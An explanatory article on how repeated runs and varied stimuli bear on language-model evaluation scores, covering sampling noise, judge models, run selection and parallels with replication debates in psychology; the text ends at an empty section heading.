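# Repeated runs and varied stimuli in AI model evaluations: what each can show

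## Runs, stimuli and scores: the parts of a model evaluation

To evaluate a language model, an evaluator gives it a set of questions or tasks, marks its answers and reports a score, usually the share it got right. Companies that build models, government institutes and academic researchers run these tests to compare models, to decide whether a model is fit for a particular job, and to judge whether it could help someone do serious harm. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, evaluators often run the whole test several times and report that the result held. What this repetition shows depends on exactly what they repeated, which the phrase "running the test again" leaves unclear.

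### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models produce text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Software called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text before the next step. The decoder may always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). The temperature, T, controls how even the probabilities are: a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. With the same scores, the leading token's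 probability rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.45 at 2. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding.

Sampling is the most obvious reason one prompt can give different answers. The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already sampled, so a different early token can change the whole solution. Often, though, only the phrasing differs. In *The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, a model suggests an unconventional name for a cat three times at a temperature of 0.2, and all three replies are variations on "Sir Whiskerflame". A scorer that looked only for that name would have given all three the same score.

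Temperature does not change what a model knows, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, but it does change how often the model is right. If the most likely token in Hydari and Iqbal's example is the correct answer, the model gets the question right 64% of the time at a temperature of 1, 87% of the time at 0.5, and always under greedy decoding. If the second most likely token is correct, the figures are 20%, 9% and 0%. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get a steadier score therefore also changes the quantity being measured. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against doing this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the new temperature. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary because of the machines that serve the model.

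### Items, wordings, stimuli and runs

An item is one question, task or scenario, regardless of how it is phrased. The wording is the instructions and format the evaluator uses to present items, and very often all items share a single template. The stimulus is all the fixed input the model receives on one attempt, which consists of the item, the wording and any system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question).

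Evaluators who use Inspect, a software framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, supply the items and the template separately. In one example from the institute's *Tutorial*, the items are mathematics problems, and the template wraps each one in the same request to solve the problem and finish with a line that starts "ANSWER:". Changing one sentence of that template would change every stimulus but none of the items. Another example in the tutorial shuffles the answer options of a multiple-choice test using a fixed seed, a starting number that makes a random procedure come out the same way each time, so each question keeps the same order of options in every run.

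A run is one complete collection of answers to a set of stimuli, and a repeated run uses the same stimuli again. Terminology varies between sources. Inspect's "sample" is a "task" in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It is a "test item" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. Both guides use "trial" for a single attempt at a single item, so a run over 100 items contains 100 trials.

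### Scorers and constructs

The scorer is whatever turns an answer into a mark. For questions with one right answer, it can be an answer key and a short program that finds the final answer in the model's reply and compares it with the key. For programming tasks, it is commonly a test suite, a set of automatic checks on the code. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that Anthropic's guide describes, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. For advice or essays, where neither method works, evaluators use human graders or a judge model, which is a second language model given written marking criteria.

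Scorers can give different results on the same replies. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, one judge model marked the same file of replies to 100 items four times at temperature zero and passed 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them. Because the replies did not change, the eleven-point spread came entirely from the marking. Scoring against an answer key avoids this variation, but the program that extracts answers from replies can misread one, and it will make the same mistake every time it scores that reply. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the raw, unscored replies and recording for each item the extracted answer, the verdict, the reason for any failure and the version of the scorer.

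Most people care about test questions as a way to measure a construct, which is an ability or tendency such as mathematical reasoning, honesty or skill at finding security flaws. Nobody can observe a construct directly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes the move from "passed 430 of 500 questions" to "has strong reasoning ability" as a leap, because it extends the score to differently worded items, other task formats and the conditions in which people will use the model.

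### An evaluation of 100 questions

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model solves everyday arithmetic problems, such as splitting bills, converting recipes and working out how long a journey takes. That ability is the construct. The evaluator writes 100 questions and uses the same prompt wording for each, asking the model to solve the problem and give the final number on the last line. The temperature is 1, and the scorer is an answer key. In five runs of the test, the model gets 71, 74, 72, 70 and 73 questions right, for a total of 360 out of 500, and the evaluator reports a score of 72%.

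*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) put each test item to its models three times, for 126 trials in each language, and every question included an instruction to answer in one word. It also scored stability, giving an item a 1 if all three trials earned the same mark. This score measures consistency regardless of correctness, so an item that a model got wrong all three times also received a 1.

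The 72% is a plain average over all 500 answers, and other ways of combining the same answers would measure something else. If a model gets a question right half the time, it has a 97% chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts and a 3% chance of five correct answers. An evaluator who counts a question as passed after any correct answer will therefore report a far higher figure than one who requires every answer to be correct. Two runs can also have similar totals even if the model got different questions right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* suggests that a comparison should count the items that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, since these can cancel out in the total.

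Across the five runs, some parts of the evaluation stay exactly as they were and others are free to move.

| Part | Same in all five runs | May differ from run to run |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The 100 questions, with their topics, their difficulty, any ambiguities, and any overlap with the model's training data | The order in which the script sends them |
| Wording | The template, the answer format it asks for, any system prompt or worked examples | Nothing |
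| Model and settings | The model's name, the temperature, any setting for how long it reasons, any safeguards | The tokens drawn; the provider's hardware and software; the model behind the name, if the provider changes it unannounced |
| Replies | Nothing | The text, the final number, refusals, replies that are cut short or never arrive |
| Scorer | The answer key, with any mistakes in it, and the program that finds the final number | Nothing here; individual verdicts, if a judge model did the marking |

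More varies between runs when the test is of an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Only the opening stimulus stays fixed. Hydari and Iqbal explain that one different token can lead to a different search query, after which the model is working from different text. The web pages and databases that the agent consults may also have changed between runs.

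### Two questions about the 72%

A reader who sees that the model scored 72% in five runs can ask whether the result would recur if the evaluator ran the same stimuli again, and whether it would recur with other stimuli that test the same construct equally well. Those could be new everyday arithmetic problems, or the old problems in different but equally clear wording. The new stimuli must be equally good tests because a set of much harder problems would lower the score without casting doubt on the original 72%.

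The five runs test whether the same stimuli would give the same score. They can't show how the score would change with new stimuli, because all five used the same problems in the same wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes this distinction in statistical terms, separating prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to a given question, from data noise, the variation that comes from using these questions rather than others from the population of possible ones. An evaluator can measure prediction noise by asking the same questions again, but cannot directly measure data noise on a fixed set of questions.

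*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a similar pair of terms. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error because they have to allow for the choice of questions, and NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This distinction concerns which questions are chosen, but stimuli can also change when the same questions are reworded. Even a large sample of questions doesn't show the effect of rewording if they all use a single template.

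Which of the two questions matters depends on what the score is for. A company checking that an update has not broken its model's handling of 100 known customer requests may care only about those requests, and repeated runs work well for that purpose. Most published scores are used to make a broader claim about an ability, which requires the result to hold when the stimuli change.

Repeated runs and varied stimuli are easy to confuse in practice. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the same textbook, opens with a colleague who re-runs an evaluation of ten models a day later and gets a different ranking, after small changes to the prompt template, the random seed and the choice of people marking the answers. The colleague learns that the ranking is fragile but, because all three changed at once, can't tell whether it would have stayed the same in a simple repetition with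 the original template.

For each question, there is a corresponding way a result can mislead. A single-run artifact is a result produced by something peculiar to one run, such as chance in sampling or a temporary fault. Suppose the evaluator had run the arithmetic test only once, and the connection had failed, so that the last 20 questions came back with empty replies, which the script marked as wrong. The score would have been about 58%. Another run on a working connection would have scored near 72%.

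A stimulus artifact is a result produced by something peculiar to the stimuli, and it recurs in every run that uses them. The Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter on validity describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between two runs, but whose problems came from a popular programming-tutorial site. The top-scoring models are the ones whose training data included that site, so the benchmark is measuring memorised solutions. The same could be true of the arithmetic test. If 30 of its 100 questions came from a website in the training data, and the model reproduces the published answers to all 30, then it is solving only 42 of the other 70. It would score about 60% on new problems of the same difficulty, but more runs of the original 100 would still give about 72%.

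## Single-run artifacts and how a repeated run exposes them

A repeated run exposes an error in the first run only if the error does not happen again in the same way. An unlucky draw of tokens or a dropped connection probably won't recur, but a mistake in the script that reads the answers will, and the second run will then seem to confirm the first.

### Chance in sampling

At any temperature above zero, the score from one run is partly luck. The five runs of the arithmetic test ranged from 70 to 74 correct answers, so an evaluator who had run it once could have reported any score in that range. A second run exposes this luck because the model samples new tokens.

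How much luck affects a score depends on the test. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, gives results from three runs of each model on each benchmark. Only the random seed changed between runs, while the prompts, settings and judge models stayed the same. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. Scores varied most on a benchmark with only 100 questions, where one changed answer moves the score by a point. The standard deviation on that benchmark was 3.1 points on average and 4.2 at worst.

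Coding agents' scores can vary more between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a study by Bjarnason and colleagues of 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points, which are within that variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a 2-point gain on the same benchmark takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

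### Variation at a temperature of zero

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but answers can still change because rounding can make a computer's sum depend on the order of addition. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so they round after each step. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 1,000 to that gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. As *LLM-42* (2026) puts it, (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c).

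Rounding would give the same result in every run if the machine always added in the same order. Hydari and Iqbal, drawing on work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, explain that the programs that do a model's arithmetic can give identical results every time their inputs have the same shape. The shape changes because a server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. A prompt may share its batch with many others when the server is busy and with none when it is not. The programs split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can get slightly different token scores.

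These differences are tiny and matter only when the two most likely tokens have almost equal scores. A change in the last digit can then reverse their order, so greedy decoding picks the other token and the rest of the answer continues from it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the cause as numerical rather than random. It still looks random to someone using a hosted service, because they can't see what else is in the batch.

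A repeated run exposes this variation if the batches differ. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2025) is an early systematic study of it. The researchers configured five hosted models to be deterministic and ran each model ten times on each of eight tasks. Accuracy varied by up to 15% across runs, and no model consistently gave the same outputs. The researchers measured agreement both on the raw text and on the answers a program extracted from it.

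### Steady totals, unsteady tasks

More recent studies of agents mostly find small changes in total scores between runs, even where individual tasks often switch between success and failure. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests agents that make software run faster, and *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tests models that operate particle physics software. *AgentLens* (2026) evaluates coding agents, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) measures how quickly agents complete computer tasks.

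| Study | Repetition | Change in total score | Change in individual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Accelerate Bench* | Eight agents, three runs | Standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points | The same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average |
| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | Ten locally run models, five runs | Average standard deviation of 0.0126, for models that score between 0.603 and 0.813 | 49 of 280 model-and-task combinations switched between pass and fail |
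| *AgentLens* | One configuration of GLM-5.1, five runs | Standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale | 16 of 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others |
| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra, five runs | Little variation | 48 of 50 tasks got the same score every time |

The last two rows differ partly because of how hard the tasks were for the model. GPT-6 Astra got full credit on 42 of its 50 tasks in every run and never got full credit on six of the other eight, which left little room for variation. The AgentLens team chose a mid-range model so that it would succeed on many tasks but not reliably.

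A model's total score stays steady across repeated runs because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of 50 repeated tasks whose results varied ranged from 18.0% for GPT-Sol to 46.0% for Sonnet, yet the average change in score was 0.03 or less for every model. On a wider set of tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once in five attempts but only 12 in all five. Someone who relies on an agent for one job would learn little from the total about how reliably it does that job.

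### Service faults, parsing errors and judges

A repeated run exposes a temporary service fault if the fault is over by the time the second run starts. If both runs happen at the same time, one outage may affect both. Some missing replies have lasting causes. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), two of 30 questions triggered a content filter on Claude Opus 4.7, probably because they mentioned drug analogues. A filter that reacts to a question's content is likely to block the same question in the next run.

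Repeated runs often fail to expose parsing errors. Suppose the program that scores the arithmetic test stops reading at a comma and so reads "1,250" as 1. It will mark every correct answer written that way as wrong in all five runs, and the totals will agree. Repetition exposes the bug only if the model sometimes leaves out the comma. The same question is then marked right in some runs and wrong in others, and an evaluator who compares the replies can see why.

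A scorer can also hide real differences between replies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a test whose scorer gave the same mark when the agent took different courses of action. The repeated scores were close together, which showed that the scorer was stable but not whether the agent behaved consistently.

Repeating a judge model's run exposes noise in its verdicts but not bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a judge called Luna made each of 82 judgments twice and reached the same verdict both times on 71. Another judge, Jev, marked a set of chemistry answers five times and changed its verdict at least once in about 3% of cases. All of those cases were borderline, with Jev's average probability that the answer met the criterion falling between 0.4 and 0.6.

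Verdicts can be consistent across runs and still be wrong. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 12 judge models over five rounds of marking at temperature zero. Agreement across the rounds was at least 95.54%, a measure designed to exclude whether the verdicts were right. A judge that always preferred the longer answer could give the same verdicts every round. The drug-discovery study took a majority vote over three rounds of judging, which reduces noise but would not remove such a preference.

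### Choosing which run to report

An evaluator with several runs can mislead readers by reporting only the best one. In *Accelerate Bench*, the leading agent, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in three rounds. A developer who published only the third result would have overstated the agent's average of 35.8% by more than four points. The expected overstatement grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5.

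A fresh run exposes the selection if the evaluator reports it whatever the result, because its score will usually fall back towards the average. Selection can also happen without any intent to flatter a model. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* compared recorded benchmark results with repeats, the recorded run tended to be the better one on tasks marked as successes and the worse one on tasks marked as failures. Sorting tasks by their recorded outcome had grouped lucky runs with the successes and unlucky runs with the failures. For the total score, evaluators usually avoid this problem by deciding how to combine the runs before seeing the results.

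### A ranking that held in one run out of three

Repeated runs help only if someone analyses them. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a language model finds more mistakes in its own work when it reviews that work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. It then reviewed them under four conditions, with three runs of each. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

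The first version of the paper stated that the same ranking held in all three runs, with the new method first. Its significance tests used only run 1. Song later re-examined the records, corrected the claim and published the scores for each run:

| Review method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, with only the finished work | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Same session, one review | 25.7 | 28.6 | 19.4 (excluded) |
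| New session, with the work and the original request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| Same session, two reviews | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 |

The new method came first in run 1 only. In that run it led the second-placed method by 11.5 points, and the test on those 30 pieces of work gave a p-value of 0.008 (the probability of a difference at least that large if the methods were equally good). The test allowed for variation among the pieces, but it couldn't show how the scores would change in another run.

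Song excluded one run because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, so nobody could confirm that they were the model's own output. Including that run would have made the new method significantly better on average than all three alternatives. Without it, the method was significantly better than only one of them, reviewing twice in the same session, and those two performed equally in run 3.

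One possible bias would have remained however many runs were done. The reviews from new sessions were in English, and those from the original session were in Korean. The scoring program matched findings to planted errors by looking for keywords shared with a Korean answer key, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit every time. Song found this by examining the scoring method; the disagreement between runs did not reveal it.

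### Three answers to each of 78 prompts

*Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses repetition well. It tests whether chatbots assign a higher risk of obesity to some groups of children than to others. The researchers sent 78 prompts to seven models three times each, always in a new conversation, and collected 1,638 replies. Most of the prompts described two ten-year-olds who differed in one respect, such as family income, and asked which child had the higher risk. A model's decision was the answer it gave in at least two of the three runs.

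A majority vote works well when a model has a clear tendency. If there are two possible answers and a model gives one of them with probability p, that answer will win a vote of three runs with probability 3p² − 2p³. A model that picks the low-income child 80% of the time will produce that majority decision about 90% of the time. At 51%, the figure rises only to 51.5%, which is still close to a coin toss. The recorded decision looks the same in both cases unless the researchers also report how the three answers split. When all three runs gave different answers, the team used the longest reply, but a reply's length doesn't indicate what the model would usually answer.

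The repeated runs give good support to the study's clearest finding. When both children had the same added risk factor, such as too little sleep, the models named the low-income child in 40 of 42 majority decisions. A single odd reply could not have produced that pattern. The researchers say that asking three times lowers the risk that single-run artifacts affect the comparisons.

The study also had too little repetition to interpret another result. When the researchers added a risk factor to the description of both children, the models' decisions changed in 81 of 252 cases. Some of those changes may be chance, since a model that is almost evenly split would reverse its majority decision about half the time even if the prompt stayed the same. A second set of three answers to each original prompt would show how often that happens.

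The team also scored replies to six prompts that mentioned no demographic group and found that three answers to the same prompt were often no more alike than answers to different prompts. They concluded that nobody should treat a score from a single run as stable.

Wang and colleagues used fixed templates, so their results don't show how the models would answer a parent who asked in their own words. They acknowledge that how far the patterns extend to more natural questions "is unknown". The wording could have affected the answers. "Which child has a higher risk" suggests that one of them does, and two of the models, DeepSeek and Gemini, never answered that the risks were equal when the prompt included a risk factor. The two models might have answered a more neutral question the same way, but three runs of the original wording can't show whether they would.

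### Twelve successes on one network

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes many runs on a single stimulus, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had them try to break in without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, after an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

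GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do this only about 5% of the time, so Astra's rate is probably higher. A single attempt would have provided much less evidence. In an earlier evaluation, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview completed a different simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone who saw only one of those attempts, chosen at random, would have had a 70% chance of seeing a failure and might have concluded that the model couldn't complete the attack.

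The runs also give a fairer picture of cost. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) leads with the quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Further down, he reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

All 12 runs used one network, so they can't show how often the model would break into others. According to Thesis9, a misconfiguration in every run also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. More runs on the same network would have had the same extra access. The institute plans to change the stimulus instead, testing attacks that start from outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold.

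One success in a sound test is enough to show that a model can break into a hardened network unaided, and repeated runs rule out a freak result. But a claim about how often the model would succeed against company networks in general would require tests on many different networks.

### When two runs are not separate

Two runs can agree because the second partly copies the first. The simplest case is a cache, a store of earlier answers that some software returns when it receives the same request again. If an evaluator forgets to turn it off, the runs may agree perfectly even though the model answered only once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* bypassed the cache for Luna's second round of judgments, and 11 of the 82 verdicts changed.

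Reusing a random seed can have the same effect on a machine that otherwise behaves identically each time. Hosted services are less predictable. In *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, Tsai and Lai (2026) used OpenAI models as simulated consumers and set no seed, because the service does not return the same output for identical seeds. They also made a separate request for each simulated person. Earlier answers in a shared conversation could have influenced later ones.

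Under greedy decoding, an evaluator who sends all copies of a prompt in one batch may also miss the variation that other batches would cause. With sampling, each copy still gets its own random draws. A faulty script is harder to notice because it can affect every run, even when the model produced each answer separately.

Repeated runs can also share software and a date. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) identifies the inference engine, the software that runs a model, as a source of score variation that evaluators had rarely documented. Five runs on one engine are all affected by it. *Dating the Model* (2026) examines the current date, which some systems insert into the system prompt without the user seeing it. For Llama 3.1 on a large multiple-choice test, changing the date moved accuracy more than changing the batch size, numerical precision or type of graphics processor did. Runs on the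 same afternoon share a date, but a run the following week has a new date and therefore a slightly different stimulus, perhaps without the evaluator's knowledge.

Evaluators can deal with most of these problems by turning off caches, using new seeds and conversations, spreading runs over time and recording the exact model version. The version matters because a name such as "jev-latest" can point to different models on different days.

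### What a failed repeat shows

If two runs on identical stimuli give different results, the cause must be chance, the servers, a change of model, the scorer or a mistake in one of the runs. The disagreement alone doesn't show which run to believe. In *HEPToolBench 1.2*, one model passed 9 tasks in the run used for the leaderboard and 10 or 11 in each of five repeats, which suggests that its published result was slightly unlucky. With only one repeat, it would have been just as reasonable to suspect the repeat.

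The usual spread between runs helps an evaluator judge whether a difference needs explaining. In the arithmetic test, the standard deviation across the five runs was about 1.6 points, so a fall from 74 to 71 needs no special explanation. A fall from 72 to 58 does, and the raw replies would show the 20 empty ones. If a result keeps disappearing when the evaluator reruns the same prompts, there is little point in asking whether it would hold with new ones.

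Tests with new stimuli also need repeated runs for comparison. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's answers to a reasoning problem with its answers to an equivalent version. GPT-5's answers matched 85.7% of the time across versions and 93.7% of the time when the researchers sent the original prompt twice. Nearly half of the disagreement that a single comparison would attribute to the new version therefore occurred with no change to the prompt. For a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, agreement was 57.3% across versions and 64.8% on exact repeats, so most of the disagreement was not due to the new version.

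As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison would be stronger if they had also repeated the equivalent version, because one presentation may produce steadier answers than the other. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) takes a similar view of repetition. Extra runs did little to make the score on its programming benchmark more precise, and were mainly useful for learning how much of the variation came from the runs and how much from the problems.

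## What a replication repeats and what it holds fixed

Psychologists have argued for decades about how much of a study to change when they repeat it. They call a repeat with the same materials and new participants a direct replication, and a test of the same idea with different materials or procedures a conceptual replication. Evaluators of language models face a similar choice. Running the arithmetic test again with its original 100 questions is close to a direct replication. A test with 100 new questions is harder to classify, because whether it repeats the old experiment or starts a different one depends on what the evaluator wanted the first 100 questions to represent.

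### Fixed and random factors

A factor is any part of a study that could have taken other values, such as the participants, the questions or the people who mark the answers. A factor is fixed if the conclusion is only about the values in the study. It is random if those values stand for a wider population that the researcher wants the conclusion to cover. In a trial that compares a new drug with a placebo, the drug is fixed because the researchers want to know about that particular drug. The patients are random because the researchers want the conclusion to apply to patients outside the trial.

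The same 100 questions can be a fixed or a random factor, depending on the claim. They are fixed for a company that cares only about those 100 requests. They are random for an evaluator who reports that a model gets 72% of everyday arithmetic right, because users will ask other questions. Even with identical data, the two claims have different margins of error, because the margin for a random factor has to include the chance variation in which values ended up in the study.

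### Replication as resampling

In *What Is a Replication?* (2020), the philosopher Edouard Machery uses these two terms to give a general account of replication. He defines a replication as an experiment that draws new samples of the components that researchers treated as random factors in the original experiment. An experiment's components are its units (usually people), treatments (including any stimuli), measurements and settings. A replication tests reliability, meaning how often the experiment would give the same result with new samples. An experiment that changes a fixed factor or samples from a different population is an extension, which tests how widely the result holds and whether it supports the researchers' conclusion.

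To apply this to the arithmetic test, the evaluator has to decide which of its parts stand for others. The answer key is fixed, and so are the model and the temperature, since the score is about that model at that setting. The answers are random because each is one of many that the model could have produced. The questions are random too, because they stand for everyday arithmetic. The prompt template is also random if the evaluator expects the 72% to hold for any clear wording, although the test samples only one template.

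A repeated run redraws only the answers, so agreement between the five runs is evidence that the score is reliable with respect to those, but not with respect to the questions or the template. Other changes to the test would count differently on Machery's account:

| New test | What changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions and template | Answers | Replication with respect to answers |
| 100 new everyday problems, same template | Answers and questions | Replication with respect to both |
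| Same questions in another clear wording | Answers and template | Replication if the first template stood for others; extension if the claim was only about that template |
| 100 problems in university algebra | The population of questions | Extension |
| Same questions, another model | A fixed factor | Extension |

A direct replication in psychology changes more than a repeated run does, because it brings in new people with different knowledge and habits. A repeated run puts the same questions to the same model, with the same training. The nearest human equivalent is asking the same 100 questions five times to one person who remembers none of the earlier rounds. Applying psychology's arguments for direct replication to repeated runs therefore somewhat overstates how informative those runs are.

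### Three dice in 36 samples

The Many Labs project (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014, *Investigating variation in replicability*) ran direct replications of 13 published psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them in the United States. Every team gave its participants the same short session of experiments through the same website. Ten effects replicated consistently. Results mostly differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between Americans and others.

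One of the ten was the retrospective gambler's fallacy, which Oppenheimer and Monin had reported in 2009. Participants imagined walking into a casino room and seeing a man roll three dice. In one version, all three came up six. In the other, two came up six and one came up three. Participants then estimated how many times the man had rolled before they came in. The rolls were independent, so the one they saw was no guide to the number of earlier ones. They still gave higher estimates after three sixes, as though a rare result must have taken many attempts. The original study also had a version with two dice, which Many Labs left out.

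The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 36 samples. If there were no effect, tests at the usual 5% threshold would give about two significant results in 36. FORRT's *The retrospective gambler's fallacy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the replication as successful.

In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* (2014), Monin and Oppenheimer, who ran the original study, welcome the result but think it leaves the main question open. They accept that people think a man who throws 6, 6, 6 has been throwing for longer than a man who throws 6, 6, 3. But no laboratory tried three threes, for example, or moved the story to a lottery or a horse race. Three threes are exactly as improbable as three sixes, at 1 in 216, so if people are reacting to improbability, three threes should raise their estimates about as much. If they are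 reacting to something about sixes, such as their value in many games, the effect should be weaker. Repeating the original pair of rolls cannot separate these explanations, however many laboratories do it.

Monin and Oppenheimer found another study from their 2009 paper more convincing. It took place in one laboratory but used 16 situations involving repeated chance events. The effect varied in strength and did not appear in every situation, but it emerged overall. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes a more pessimistic view from Epstein, who saw "little likelihood" that even a replicable result would hold across minor changes in the stimuli.

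The authors' preference makes sense because a claim about how people reason about chance has to hold for more than one pair of dice rolls. The 16 situations are weaker evidence about who reasons this way, since one laboratory ran the study. Many Labs provides stronger evidence on that point. The mixed results also show that a single stimulus can mislead in either direction. A researcher who happened to choose one of the situations without the effect could have repeated it in 36 laboratories and concluded that the fallacy did not exist.

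Like the dice study, nine of the 12 other studies that Many Labs repeated used a single vignette or set of stimuli, by Monin and Oppenheimer's count. They blame this partly on incentives. Four vignettes are too few to treat as a random factor, so a researcher who uses four has to analyse them as fixed, and reviewers may ask why the effect was stronger in some than in others. A researcher who can't write 30 is therefore better off using one. In their reply, Klein and colleagues agreed that the project "tested just a single operationalization" of each effect, meaning one concrete procedure for testing a general idea.

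### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psycholinguists encountered this problem long before Many Labs. Suppose a researcher tests whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs by showing 20 of each to 50 people. Suppose also that there is no general difference, but these 20 nouns happen to be slightly easier than these 20 verbs. The 50 people will tend to be faster on the nouns, and another 500 people would too. If the analysis accounts only for variation between people, the larger sample will make the researcher more confident of a difference that exists only in those 40 words.

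Herbert Clark (1973) gave the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to the mistake of analysing words as a fixed factor and then drawing a conclusion about language in general. According to *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman raised the issue in 1964, and Clark's paper brought it to prominence. Treating stimuli as fixed is not a mistake when the study includes all the ones that matter, as a study of the seven days of the week would.

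Clark's remedy combines two test statistics. F1 compares the difference between nouns and verbs with its variation between people, and F2 compares it with the variation between words. The combined statistic is

min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2),

which is always smaller than either of them. If F1 is 12 and F2 is 3, it comes to 2.4. If the researcher tests so many more people that F1 rises to 1,200 while F2 stays at 3, it reaches only 2.99. In practice F2 would rise a little too, because each word's average becomes more exact, but the differences between the words would limit it.

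Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), used simulations to measure how much this matters. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. At a 5% threshold, that would mean finding an effect in at least half of the experiments where none existed. The combined statistic was very conservative when the words differed little, so it would miss some real effects.

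The fallacy also occurs in brain imaging, where studies often record responses to a sample of faces or words. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) argue in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* that the standard analyses support conclusions only about the exact stimuli in each study.

Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, argue that a replication should use a new but comparable sample of stimuli, just as it does with participants. Few psychologists would retest a study's original participants to find out whether its result holds for other people, but many reuse its original stimuli without comment. Their example is the risky shift, the finding that people favour riskier choices after discussing them in a group. Almost all of the research on it used one set of stimuli, which later turned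 out to be highly unrepresentative, so each new study that reused the set was affected by the same peculiarities.

They also show that more participants cannot make up for too few stimuli, because statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, typically levels off below 100% however many people take part. They therefore recommend larger sets of stimuli, which may replace the originals or include them.

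### What exact repetition does better

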